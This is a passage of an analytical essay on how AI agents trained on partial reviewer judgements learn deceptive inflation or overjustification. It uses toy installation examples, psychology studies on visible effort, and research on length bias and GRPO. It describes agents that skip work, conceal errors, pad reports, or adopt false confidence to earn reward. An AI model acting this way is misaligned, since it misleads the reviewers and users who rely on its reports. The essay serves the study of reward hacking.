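The researchers then varied the penalty and the reviewer's belief together, keeping the success rate at 0.5, to see whether the learned policy switched where the formulas predicted. The policy matched the predictions in every CUDA case and in all but four NumPy cases. In those four, the agent chose verbose logging where the theory predicted skipping.

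The four exceptions probably come from the form of the reward model. It scores a trajectory by adding up the scores of its states, and Leon Lang notes in a footnote to his blog post about the work, *Paper Blogpost When Your AIs Deceive You*, that such a sum may be unable to represent the apparent returns. In the NumPy example it generally cannot. An agent that tries to install NumPy without Python fails, and the reviewer rates that attempt 1 point below doing nothing. Once Python is in place, the reviewer rates a failed attempt 1 + 5p_D points below a silent log. The model has to fit both gaps with the same two scores, one for failing and one for being finished, so it settles on a gap between them. With Python in place, this understates how much worse the reviewer considers a failed attempt than stopping, which would tip the agent towards trying in close cases. In the CUDA example, Lang and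 colleagues assume the same suspicion with and without the drivers, so the two gaps are equal and a sum of state scores can fit the reviewer's judgements exactly.

The simulation is a good check on the algebra and on whether a fitted reward model behaves as the theory predicts. But it used no human participants and trained no language model, so it cannot show whether real graders' trust in a silent log is 0.1 or 0.9. The examples also give the agent unusually few options, with no setting that prints one short line after a successful NumPy installation, and the reviewer cannot ask a question or inspect the machine.

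### When reviewers learn from experience

These calculations treat the reviewer's belief as fixed. Real reviewers change their minds as they learn what agents do, and agents trained on the new judgements change in turn. Filan described the resulting difficulty in a conversation with Emmons. If he believes a robot has an 80% chance of being deceptive, training gives him one that overjustifies, but if he believes the chance is 1%, training gives him one that deceives. His belief is accurate only if training under it produces a robot that matches it.

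The NumPy example shows how hard that can be. Suppose reviewers start with an agent that always runs the quiet installation. Every silent log then means the installation succeeded, because failures leave an error message, and reviewers learn from experience to trust silence completely. In the next round of training, skipping scores 5 and the quiet installation scores 2, so the agent stops installing NumPy. When the reviewers discover this, their trust drops to zero. Skipping now scores 0, the quiet installation scores −0.5 and verbose logging scores 1.5, so training selects verbose logging.

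The process stops there because every log now contains either pages of output or an error message, so the reviewers no longer see a silent log that might change their minds. An earlier agent's behavior justified their distrust, and nothing the current agent does can confirm or refute it. Intermediate trust doesn't solve the problem. At a trust of exactly 0.3, the agent is indifferent between verbose logging and skipping the installation, but it still never installs quietly. A silent log would then always mean a skipped installation, so a trust of 0.3 would be too high.

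The CUDA example with poor odds is similar. If the agent stops after the drivers, reviewers learn that a lack of reported errors is innocent, and the next agent exploits this by discarding its errors. Once reviewers find out, they take a lack of reported errors as a sign of concealed failure, so the agent after that lets its failure show. In both examples, the only policy that can last when reviewers are accurate is the one that spends effort on display.

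This is consistent with the result that true and apparent returns are equal when the reviewer knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, because that result requires the reviewer to reinterpret silence for each policy being compared. A silent log would then count as a success when it comes from the quiet installer and as nothing when it comes from the agent that skips, so the quiet installation would score 2 and win. If the reviewer instead holds one belief about what silence usually means and revises it only after a new agent has been trained, the agent can exploit that belief until then.

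Filan asked Emmons whether accurate beliefs would make the problem disappear. Emmons said they would if they matched reality in every case, but a reviewer with well-calibrated expectations can still lack the evidence to judge a particular case. He gave the example of a robot that washes the dishes in a room without a camera. The robot could come out holding a clean porcelain plate to show that it had done the job, but that takes time, leaves the plate in the wrong place and risks breaking it.

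### Choosing what to believe

A reviewer whose honest beliefs lead to a poor result might do better by deliberately adopting different ones. Emmons and his co-authors called this "strategically choosing B", where B is the rule the reviewer uses to form beliefs from observations. They imagined a game in which the reviewer first commits to a B, and training then finds the policy that scores best against it. Emmons told Filan that some choices of B would definitely lead to better behaviour. An overly suspicious reviewer gets a robot that spends all its time showing that it isn't destroying the house, while an overly trusting one may teach the robot that destroying the house is welcome.

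For NumPy, with even odds and r = 1, trust below 0.3 produces a true return of 1.5, and trust above 0.3 produces 0. The reviewer should therefore act distrustful, even if they privately think the agent is probably doing its work. For CUDA, with a 10% chance of success, suspicion above 0.83 produces −2.5 and suspicion below it produces −3.4, so distrust is again the better choice. The reviewer cannot reach the best policy in either case by choosing a belief about silence.

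In practice, a company could make this choice in its instructions to graders. A rule that graders must treat every unreported step as not done would set trust in silent logs to zero, whatever the graders believed. To use a less strict rule, the company would need to know how capable the agent is. With r = 1, an agent that succeeds half the time installs NumPy if trust is below 0.3, so a trust of 0.2 is low enough. For an agent that succeeds only 30% of the time, the threshold is 0.1, so it doesn't install NumPy at the same level of trust.

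Filan noted that people rate a robot's behaviour before its training is complete, so their beliefs can rationally differ from the final policy. He suggested that someone who prefers overjustification to deception might want to be "a little bit paranoid". Emmons said that he and his co-authors had not yet analysed how training could reach a good equilibrium. Li and colleagues also model oversight as a game with an equilibrium, but their monitor reads the whole trajectory, so it adds information instead of choosing how to interpret missing information.

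Emmons accepted Filan's view of overjustification as a tax on caution, although he preferred "cautious" to "paranoid" because the suspicion may be perfectly rational. He added that display is also useful during training, because an agent that acts where people cannot see it may have to spend some effort showing them what it did before they can give it correct feedback. Filan distinguished this from the tax because it concerns how an agent learns what people want, while the tax concerns what people should expect of the agent once training has settled.

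The two examples let us estimate how many points are lost when a reviewer is suspicious enough to prevent skipping and concealment. On NumPy, the loss is half a point, which comes from reading verbose logs after the half of attempts that succeed. On the machine where CUDA has an even chance of installing, there is no loss. On the machine where CUDA will almost certainly fail, the loss is 3.5 points, because leaving CUDA alone would serve the user best, but a suspicious reviewer gives the agent no credit for that.

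## Why do reviewers reward visible effort?

In the NumPy example, the verbose log earned its score because it proved that the agent had not skipped the installation. But people also give credit for effort that proves little about the result, sometimes even when they can see the result. Training on either kind of judgement encourages agents to display effort, but giving reviewers a better view of the work changes their judgements only if they were looking for proof.

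### The effort heuristic

In 2004 the psychologists Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt described the effort heuristic, the habit of judging how good something is by how much work seems to have gone into it. In one experiment, participants read the same poem but were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. The 18-hour group rated it more highly and thought it was worth more money. In another, participants judged two paintings by Deborah Kleven. Half heard that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, the rest heard the reverse, and people tended to prefer whichever they thought had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on the hours no less than novices did. In the last experiment, participants judged pictures of medieval arms and armour that had supposedly taken the smith 15 or 110 hours, and the stated hours influenced their judgments more when the picture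 was blurred.

A reviewer who has only an agent's summary is much like someone looking at the blurred picture. Relying on effort is reasonable in that situation, up to a point. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of psychological research, notes that books and papers that took a long time to write and revise are usually better, other things being equal, although a quick, inspired idea can also be excellent.

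Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments with new participants and replicated only the painting result. A revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. People's beliefs about good work also affect what they infer from effort. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted participants to think that good art takes either effort or talent, and found that this changed what they concluded from the same information about effort. Graders whose instructions praise thoroughness may therefore reward effort more than graders whose instructions praise skill.

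### The labor illusion

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) let people watch effort rather than telling them about it, as Kruger and his co-authors had. They built a mock travel website on which everyone searched for the same trip and got the same flights at the same prices. Some of the 266 participants saw only a progress bar while they waited, and others also saw a running list of the airlines and fare sites being searched. The running list raised the average rating of the service's perceived value from 4.96 to 5.36 on a seven-point scale.

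In the next experiment, 118 people tried two such sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose. When the slow site showed its search, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

Two further experiments make it less likely that people rate a visible search highly simply because they infer that it has found the best fare. In one, some participants saw a list of about a hundred sites and then waited 30 seconds without seeing the search run, while others watched it. Those who saw only the list estimated that the service had searched more sites (53 on average, against 28), yet they rated it lower (4.49 against 5.13). In the other experiment, the site searched either 3 or 36 sources. Showing the search raised ratings, but the number of sources had no detectable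 effect. That experiment had only 116 participants in four groups, so it could have missed a modest effect, and the benefit of showing the search was not statistically significant in the three-source condition. The ratings were consistent with visible effort making people feel grateful, and gratitude making them value the service more.

Visible effort can lower ratings when the result is bad. On a mock dating site, every participant got a match with the same compatibility score, but some matches had more attractive photographs than others. After an attractive match, the rating was 4.06 with a 15-second wait and a visible search, and 3.34 with instant results, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After an unattractive match, the same display lowered the rating from 3.24 to 2.47. Buell and Norton attribute this drop to people blaming a service that tries hard and still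 does badly. An agent that reports great effort on a failed repair may escape this penalty if the reviewer never sees the result.

### Effort in AI answers

Visitors to compar:IA, the French government's site for comparing AI models, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared on screen as the model wrote it, or showed a stored answer all at once. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 265 texts that visitors had judged in both forms. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared as it was written and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called it incorrect more often when it appeared all at once.

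Among answers that unfolded, slower ones had no detectable advantage. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. This resembles the travel-site result, where seeing the work mattered but the amount of work did not. But Chen and colleagues point out that unfolding text may also be easier to follow, while people may skim a finished block. Their data cannot separate this explanation from a preference for visible effort. The experiment shows very clearly that something besides the text affects people's votes, but it is less clear that effort is the cause.

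In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people an AI assistant whose first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The rest of the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. The delay was artificial, so it carried no information about quality, but people in the 2-second group still rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than people in the 9- and 20-second groups did. Participants often interpreted the longer waits as deliberation, though a long wait sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt the system's reliability. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026), where a chatbot displayed its thinking, also took thinking time as a sign of effort.

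People also tend to enjoy AI writing more when they think it took more effort. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco (2026) had 254 people read a story of about 200 words that was labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written, or unlabeled. The labels did not change average ratings, but readers guessed that stories labeled as human-written had taken far longer to write. Readers who inferred more effort enjoyed the story more, even among those who believed an AI had written it. However, enjoying the story may have led readers to think it took longer to write, rather than the reverse.

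An agent usually can't control how fast its words appear, so training is unlikely to teach it to exploit any preference reviewers have for slow answers, but it can control how much it writes. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of AI answers in which one was objectively better. Many preferred the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. Clarity is useful, so some of these choices may have been sensible, but an agent can add detail without improving the answer. The next section covers whether the appeal of detail explains the preference for longer answers.

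### Two tasks and one measure

A reviewer's preference for visible effort can make the work worse by drawing effort away from what the reviewer can't measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described this effect in 1991, in a model of employees who have several tasks. If an employer can measure only one of two tasks and pays for it, employees with limited time will shift effort from the other task to that one. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

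In the leap-day example, suppose the agent has 100 minutes, and spends e₁ of them on the explanation and e₂ on the repair. The user's value is

√e₁ + 2√e₂.

The square roots mean that each extra minute helps less than the one before, and the 2 means that the user cares more about the repair. The best split is the one at which a further minute would add equally to either task:

1 / (2√e₁) = 2 / (2√e₂), so e₂ = 4e₁.

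The agent should spend 20 minutes on the explanation and 80 on the repair, which gives a value of 22.4. If reviewers see only the explanation and only their scores guide the agent, it spends the full 100 minutes explaining and the value drops to 10.

Real agents are less extreme, because training also gives them some tendency to do what users want when no one is scoring it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, add this to the model. An agent divides an effort budget, B, among several qualities of its work. Each quality has a true weight, w, and the evaluation gives each measured quality a reward weight, r. The alignment gap, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how far the evaluation, as opposed to the user's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then behaves as if it were maximising value with these effective weights:

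- on a measured quality, λr + (1 − λ)w;
- on an unmeasured quality, (1 − λ)w.

Suppose the evaluation rewards the explanation at its true weight (r = w = 1) but does not reward the repair, which has a true weight of w = 2. As the alignment gap widens, the effective weight on the explanation stays at 1, while the effective weight on the repair shrinks.

| Alignment gap (λ) | Effective weight on repair | Minutes explaining | Minutes repairing | Value to user |
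|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 | 80 | 22.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 21.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 86 | 14 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The reviewers in this example reward explanations at their proper value, but the agent still spends too long on them because nobody rewards the repair.

Wang and Huang's main result, Proposition 1, generalises this. If the alignment gap is above zero and the evaluation misses at least one quality, the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into a missed quality, and puts in less whenever the ideal and actual splits both give that quality some effort. The user always gets less total value than they could. The proof assumes that work has more than one quality, evaluation covers only some of them, agents respond to evaluation, and effort is limited and has diminishing returns. They present the result as a version of Holmström and Milgrom's and have not yet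 tested their predictions in experiments.

Wang and Huang describe their axioms as ones no alignment researcher should find deniable, but their proof assumes more than the axiom about evaluation states. That axiom is only that an evaluation compresses many qualities into fewer numbers, while the proof works only if the evaluation gives some qualities no weight. A reviewer who could see everything and scored the job at √e₁ + 2√e₂ would be compressing two qualities into one number, and an agent maximising that number would choose the ideal split. So the result applies to reviewers who cannot see part of the work. It does not establish Wang and Huang's suggestion that a single overall score is the worst kind of evaluation.

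The paper also proposes a distortion index to predict where an agent will put in too much effort. The index is a quality's effective weight divided by its true weight. For qualities with the same returns to effort, an index above 1 is supposed to mean too much effort on a measured quality, and an index below 1 too little. This can fail when the budget is fixed, so the index needs to be compared across tasks rather than with 1. For example, if λ is 0.5 and the reward weight on the explanation falls from 1 to 0.9, its index is 0.95, which predicts too little explaining. But the agent would spend 47 minutes on the explanation instead of the ideal 20, because the weight on the repair has fallen much further.

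Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, since each pair of tools that can interact adds something to check. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Unless evaluation grows as fast as the number of these pairs, the share of the work it covers shrinks towards zero. This is a reason to expect more distortion in agents than in chatbots, although a single check of the final result can sometimes cover many interactions.

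The assumption that total effort is fixed is also open to question. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* reports food-service experiments in which customers could see the staff at work and the staff could see the customers. Customer-reported quality rose by 22.2% and throughput times fell by 19.2%. Customers' preference for visible effort may explain the higher ratings, but it cannot explain the faster service. Employees who could see their customers felt more appreciated, so visibility may have increased their total effort instead of moving it from one task to another. An agent with a fixed limit on its steps cannot increase its total effort in the same way.

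Whether the shift from repairing to explaining is overjustification depends on what the reviewer assumes about the unseen repair. The repair is worth 17.9 points at the ideal split and 14.1 at an even split. If the reviewer always assumes 10, moving to the even split cuts the underestimation from 7.9 points to 4.1 and the true return from 22.4 to 21.2, which meets both conditions for overjustification. But as with the skipped NumPy installation, the underestimation falls only because there is less good work to underrate. If the reviewer always assumes 18, the same shift raises the overestimation from 0.1 to 3.9 and is deceptive inflation.

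### When a costly signal separates good work from bad

Wang and Huang's model leaves out the possibility that display carries information about the hidden work. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market shows how even a wasteful activity can carry such information. Employers cannot observe which applicants are productive. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. A unit of education costs the productive worker 0.5 and the unproductive worker 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The productive worker gains by studying, because 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 is more than the 1 he would get otherwise. The unproductive worker would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he does better without the education. Employers can then tell the two apart by their education, even if it teaches them nothing, because it costs the unproductive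 worker more.

An agent's padding lacks this safeguard, because it leaves the user worse off, not the agent. Emmons told Filan that one could describe the agent as worse off too, since it falls short of what its designers wanted, but training maximises only the reviewer's estimate, and by that estimate the agent loses nothing. An agent that failed can therefore write a two-page report as easily as one that succeeded.

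Where the agent does have a limited number of steps, Spence's condition may even be reversed. Stopping to write uses steps that an agent close to a working repair needs, but an agent that has run out of ideas has no better use for them. The agent with the worse work therefore sacrifices less progress by displaying effort, and a long account of that effort could be a bad sign.

Visible signs of diligence still distinguish good work from bad if an agent that did bad work could not have produced them, as with the verbose NumPy log. A test log also meets this condition if the testing software writes it and it shows that the test failed before the repair and passed afterwards. In both cases, the time the user loses adds nothing to the evidence. The two-page report in the leap-day example is convincing only as long as agents whose repairs failed rarely write one.

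A reviewer can put a number on that. Suppose 70% of repairs work, and that 90% of the working ones and 10% of the failed ones come with a two-page report. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a repair with such a report works:

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 95%.

If 90% of the failed repairs also came with a report, the probability that a repair worked would stay at 70%, and the report would provide no evidence either way. Training can push agents towards this situation, because a report earns credit whether or not the repair works.

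### The rational reviewer and the biased reviewer

A rational reviewer gives visible effort as much weight as this calculation supports. Without better evidence, the reviewer prefers the padded repair to the plain one, losing some time but gaining real information. Emmons was referring to this benefit when he told Filan that he would not necessarily call overjustification a new danger. He thought it worked against deception, because the same training that encourages an agent to hide its failures also gives it a reason to reveal its successes.

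A biased reviewer gives credit for effort whether or not it proves anything. Suppose this reviewer can see that both leap-day repairs work, and correctly values the plain one at 10. The padded one is worth 9, but the reviewer adds 2 points for diligence and scores it at 11. The reviewer underestimates neither repair, so the padded policy does not meet the definition of overjustification. It is deceptive inflation, because it raises overestimation from 0 to 2 and looks better than the plain policy, even though its report is entirely true. If the reviewer were also only 70% sure of the plain repair, as in the original example, the padded policy would show both overjustification and deceptive inflation.

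The experiments include evidence of both kinds of reviewer. Working hours affected judgements more when the pictures were blurred, as one would expect from people short of evidence. The travel-site results look more like bias, because everyone could see the same flights and the amount of searching made no detectable difference. Reviewers can also fall between the two, by still relying on a sign that was informative until agents learned to produce it regardless.

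The 2 points may not be an error, however. Most people who tried both travel sites chose to wait for the one that showed its work, perhaps because they enjoyed it more. If the reviewer values watching effort, those points belong in the true return, and the padded repair is worth 11 to that reviewer. This argument is strongest when the reviewer is also the customer. A paid grader who enjoys a thorough account does not have to maintain the fourteen extra tests, and the user who has to maintain them may not value the show of diligence.

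We can tell the two reviewers apart by letting them run the repaired program and confirm that the crash is gone. The rational reviewer then values the plain repair at 10 and the padded one at 9, and so no longer prefers the padding. The biased reviewer still scores the padded repair at 11.

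## Is the preference for longer answers a case of overjustification?

Researchers have measured length more closely than any other sign of effort. Reviewers tend to rate a longer answer above a shorter one of equal quality, which researchers call length bias, and language models that learn from these ratings write longer answers. This is overjustification if the extra words show that a good answer is good but leave the user worse off. But padding can also make a poor answer look better, and sometimes a longer answer is more useful.

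### What early RLHF rewarded

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. The researchers trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of preference data: people's ratings of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and automatically generated comparisons of dialogue replies. RLHF made the answers longer and raised their reward in all three cases. But when the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the reward gain on the general questions remained.

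They also replaced the reward model with a formula that took account of nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

If the target is 156 tokens, an answer of that length earns 1 and an answer half as long earns 0.5. The win rates in the table show how often a panel of AI annotators preferred each trained model's answers to those of the model before RLHF.

| Preference data | Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward |
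|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences, but this does not mean that the annotators merely counted words. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, those answers won only 48% of comparisons on general questions and 52% on dialogue, even though they were longer than the answers from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the original model ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to become more descriptive to write more.

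The reward model for general questions had learned little apart from length. When the researchers balanced its training data to remove the advantage of longer answers, its accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

Length also distorted the benchmarks. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and developers could raise their scores by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by fitting a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model under test and the difference in length, then estimating the win rate with that difference set to zero. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from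 0.93 to 0.98.

The closer match suggests that the AI judge had favoured length more than the voters did, though the voters may still favour it somewhat. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an AI annotator told to prefer the longer answer agreed with 57% of human choices on Chatbot Arena. Under the standard preference formula with β = 1, a 57% preference corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 points. Some of that difference may reflect real quality, but training can turn even a small advantage into a large change in behaviour.

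### Newer reward models

More recent reward models do not all favour longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. The researchers asked a small language model to rewrite the correct answers at two to three times the length, and the long versions averaged 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The last column gives the result for long answers after a correction.

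| Reward model | Correct answer, usual length | Correct answer, long | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at the usual length, so its 83.7% reflects the extra words. The other four did worse when the correct answer was long. Fein and colleagues conclude that length bias persists but can now favor either longer or shorter answers. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and in some cases they overcorrected, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one.

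The correction works inside the reward model, which represents each answer as a long list of numbers before scoring it. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for long and short correct answers, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length, and removed each list's component along that direction. DeBERTa's accuracy returned to chance, and the newer models regained some or most of the accuracy they had lost.

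The test covers deliberate padding on problems that need little explanation, and it doesn't directly compare a long correct answer with a short one. On a broader benchmark, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. This could be because the models are biased towards length or because the longer answers were better. Lamparth and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations by having one model write 64 answers to each request and correlating score with length among them. For the newer reward models, the average correlation was between −0.06 and 0.13 on general requests and close to zero on mathematics. These models therefore seem roughly neutral about ordinary variation in length but give lower scores to heavily padded answers, which gives an agent little reason to use extra words to display its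 work.

### Why answers still doubled in length

Training against one of these newer reward models can nevertheless make answers much longer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B against Skywork-Llama-8B, which had marked down long answers in the mathematics test. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO generates several answers to the same request and gives each one an advantage:

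advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Under ordinary GRPO, the average answer on the Arena-Hard benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Li and colleagues prevented this by rescaling each reward before computing the advantage:

rescaled reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group).

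The constant α sets how strong the penalty is. With α = 0.33, a perfect answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. Because the penalty is relative to the group, answers are not penalized more when the request needs long ones.

Li and colleagues multiply the reward instead of subtracting a length penalty, because subtraction lets the model increase its reward without doing the task. If the penalty is 0.1 points per 100 tokens and a wrong answer earns nothing, a wrong answer of 300 tokens scores −0.3 and one of 100 tokens scores −0.1, so training favours shorter wrong answers. With multiplication, both score zero. Every subtractive penalty they tried lowered performance on the task.

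| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Rescaled rewards | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Most of the rise from 77.2 to 92.8 came from the training itself, since ordinary GRPO also reached 90.6. But the extra thousand tokens in each ordinary GRPO answer did not improve the judges' scores. Arena-Hard does not correct for length, so any bias towards long answers would have helped the ordinary GRPO model. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9, while rescaling raised it to 44.1.

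The training records show that the reward model did not require long answers, since the model trained with rescaled rewards wrote shorter ones and earned about as much of the original reward as the wordy model. The length penalty was also small: for chat, Li and colleagues set α to 0.00133, which multiplies the reward of an average-length answer by 0.9987 and that of an answer twice as long by 0.9973. Such a small difference can matter because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group. When all the answers score nearly the same, a slight advantage for length can push training toward longer answers, and a slight penalty can cancel that advantage. This would explain how a nearly neutral reward model led to answers twice as long, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

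Length can grow even without a reviewer. Li and colleagues also trained a reasoning model on mathematics, with a program that checked only the final answers. On one benchmark, ordinary GRPO increased the average output from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens with no change in accuracy. With rescaling, the model used 1,764 tokens and was slightly more accurate. Because the program did not check the working, looking diligent could not earn a reward, so the growth under ordinary GRPO was not a display of diligence.

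### Where the pressure goes next

Removing the reward for length may lead a model to exploit something else. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against the same Skywork-Llama-8B reward model. Four training runs had no length penalty, four subtracted a moderate penalty for each token, and four subtracted a strong one.

| Length penalty | Average tokens | Correct on trivia questions | Average stated confidence | Correct on multiple-choice questions |
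|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Moderate | 188 | 52% | 82% | 61% |
| Strong | 170 | 41% | 84% | 62% |

Under the strong penalty, the model answered fewer trivia questions correctly but stated more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging adds words, and that reward models already favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues had found such a preference when they added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers and the reward models' accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points on average.

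The loss of accuracy is better established than the shift to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in the gap between them came from wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the trained model's rewards had come to depend more on confidence. They also used a subtractive penalty, the kind that lowered performance in Li and colleagues' experiments. Their limit of 256 tokens per answer left little room for length to grow.

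If the shift is real, a developer who penalises only length could replace overjustification with deceptive inflation. Unlike padding, a confident tone takes up none of the user's time, and an agent can adopt it just as easily when its answer is wrong.

Ordinary tests might not reveal this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or removes something useful, even if the testers know the true value of every answer. A correction's effect depends on the model being trained. Removing the reward for length will lower quality if the model's longer answers tend to be its better ones, and raise it if they tend to be worse. The fixed test answers come from elsewhere, so they are the same in both cases.

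They found a practical example in an existing correction, which estimates how scores rise with length across many requests and subtracts that trend. Across all requests together, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same request, and among those answers the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Choosing the answer that the AllenAI reward model scored highest out of 64 gave the correct solution to 71.5% of mathematics problems before the correction and 67.9% after it.

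Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising a model against the corrected reward and then measuring its accuracy, length, confidence and tendency to agree with users. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward bias, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

### Three kinds of added length

Padding can raise a chat answer's rating in the same two ways as in the leap-day repair. Suppose a user asks a chat model whether their laptop can take more memory. A correct one-line answer is worth 10 points, but the reviewer doesn't look up the laptop and thinks such answers are right 60% of the time, so the reviewer values it at 6. A page of technical detail convinces the reviewer, but reading it takes up user time worth 1 point. If the answer is correct, the page is overjustification, like the padded repair. If the answer is wrong and the detail is invented, the page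 is deceptive inflation, like the report of invented tests.

A longer answer can also win because it is better. Suppose the model adds fitting instructions that the user needs, and both the answer's actual value and the reviewer's estimate of it rise to 12. Like the technical detail, the instructions remove the reviewer's 4-point underestimate, but they also make the answer more valuable, so adding them is neither failure.

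Longer answers are useful often enough that crude corrections for length do damage. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which two methods for removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people favour longer answers. Length seems to help most when the extra text is reasoning. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the company DatologyAI compared small models that answer questions about images. Its own concise models did at least as well as generically verbose ones in every group of tasks. A model that wrote out its reasoning beat the concise one in four of the eight groups at 2 billion parameters, but in only one at 4 billion. DatologyAI has an interest in this result because it sells data curation, the method it used to make its models concise.

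Telling overjustification from deceptive inflation is much harder. Suppose a reviewer scores a long answer 2 points above a short one, although it is worth 1 point less. The reviewer may be overrating the long answer by 3 points, which makes the padding deceptive inflation, or underrating the short answer by 3 points, which makes it overjustification. The reviewer makes the same choices in both cases, because they depend only on the difference between the two apparent values. Experiments that show a preference for length therefore cannot by themselves establish which failure it causes. Researchers would also need to know how reviewers value each answer on its own, for instance by asking them how likely a short answer is to be correct and comparing their estimates with how often such answers are correct.

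DeBERTa comes closest to a clear case. It did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, so evidence of correctness probably does not explain its preference for long correct answers. Training a model on its scores would probably reward padding in wrong answers too, although Fein and colleagues did not test long wrong answers.

### When the reviewer reads every word

A chat answer fits the theory less easily than an agent's report, because a reviewer who reads the whole answer has seen everything the user will receive. In Lang and colleagues' original model, this reviewer does not underrate the answer, so adding words cannot be overjustification. If the reviewer still favours a longer answer of equal value, that preference is an error the original model does not include.

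The laptop example avoids this only because the reviewer reads the one-line answer without checking whether it is true. The example therefore counts as overjustification only if limited attention or knowledge counts as partial observability. Lang and Forré's later version of the model allows this, as in their example of a proof the reader cannot check.

But limited attention does not always make reviewers underrate short answers. A reviewer with time to look up one fact can fully check a one-line answer, but only a small part of a page that makes twelve claims. Padding then hides faults, and the more likely failure is deceptive inflation. A longer answer can be a case of overjustification only if reading the explanation is easier than checking the claim without it, as when a few lines of working show that a surprising sum is right.

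## Do checklist graders and AI judges pay for signs of diligence?

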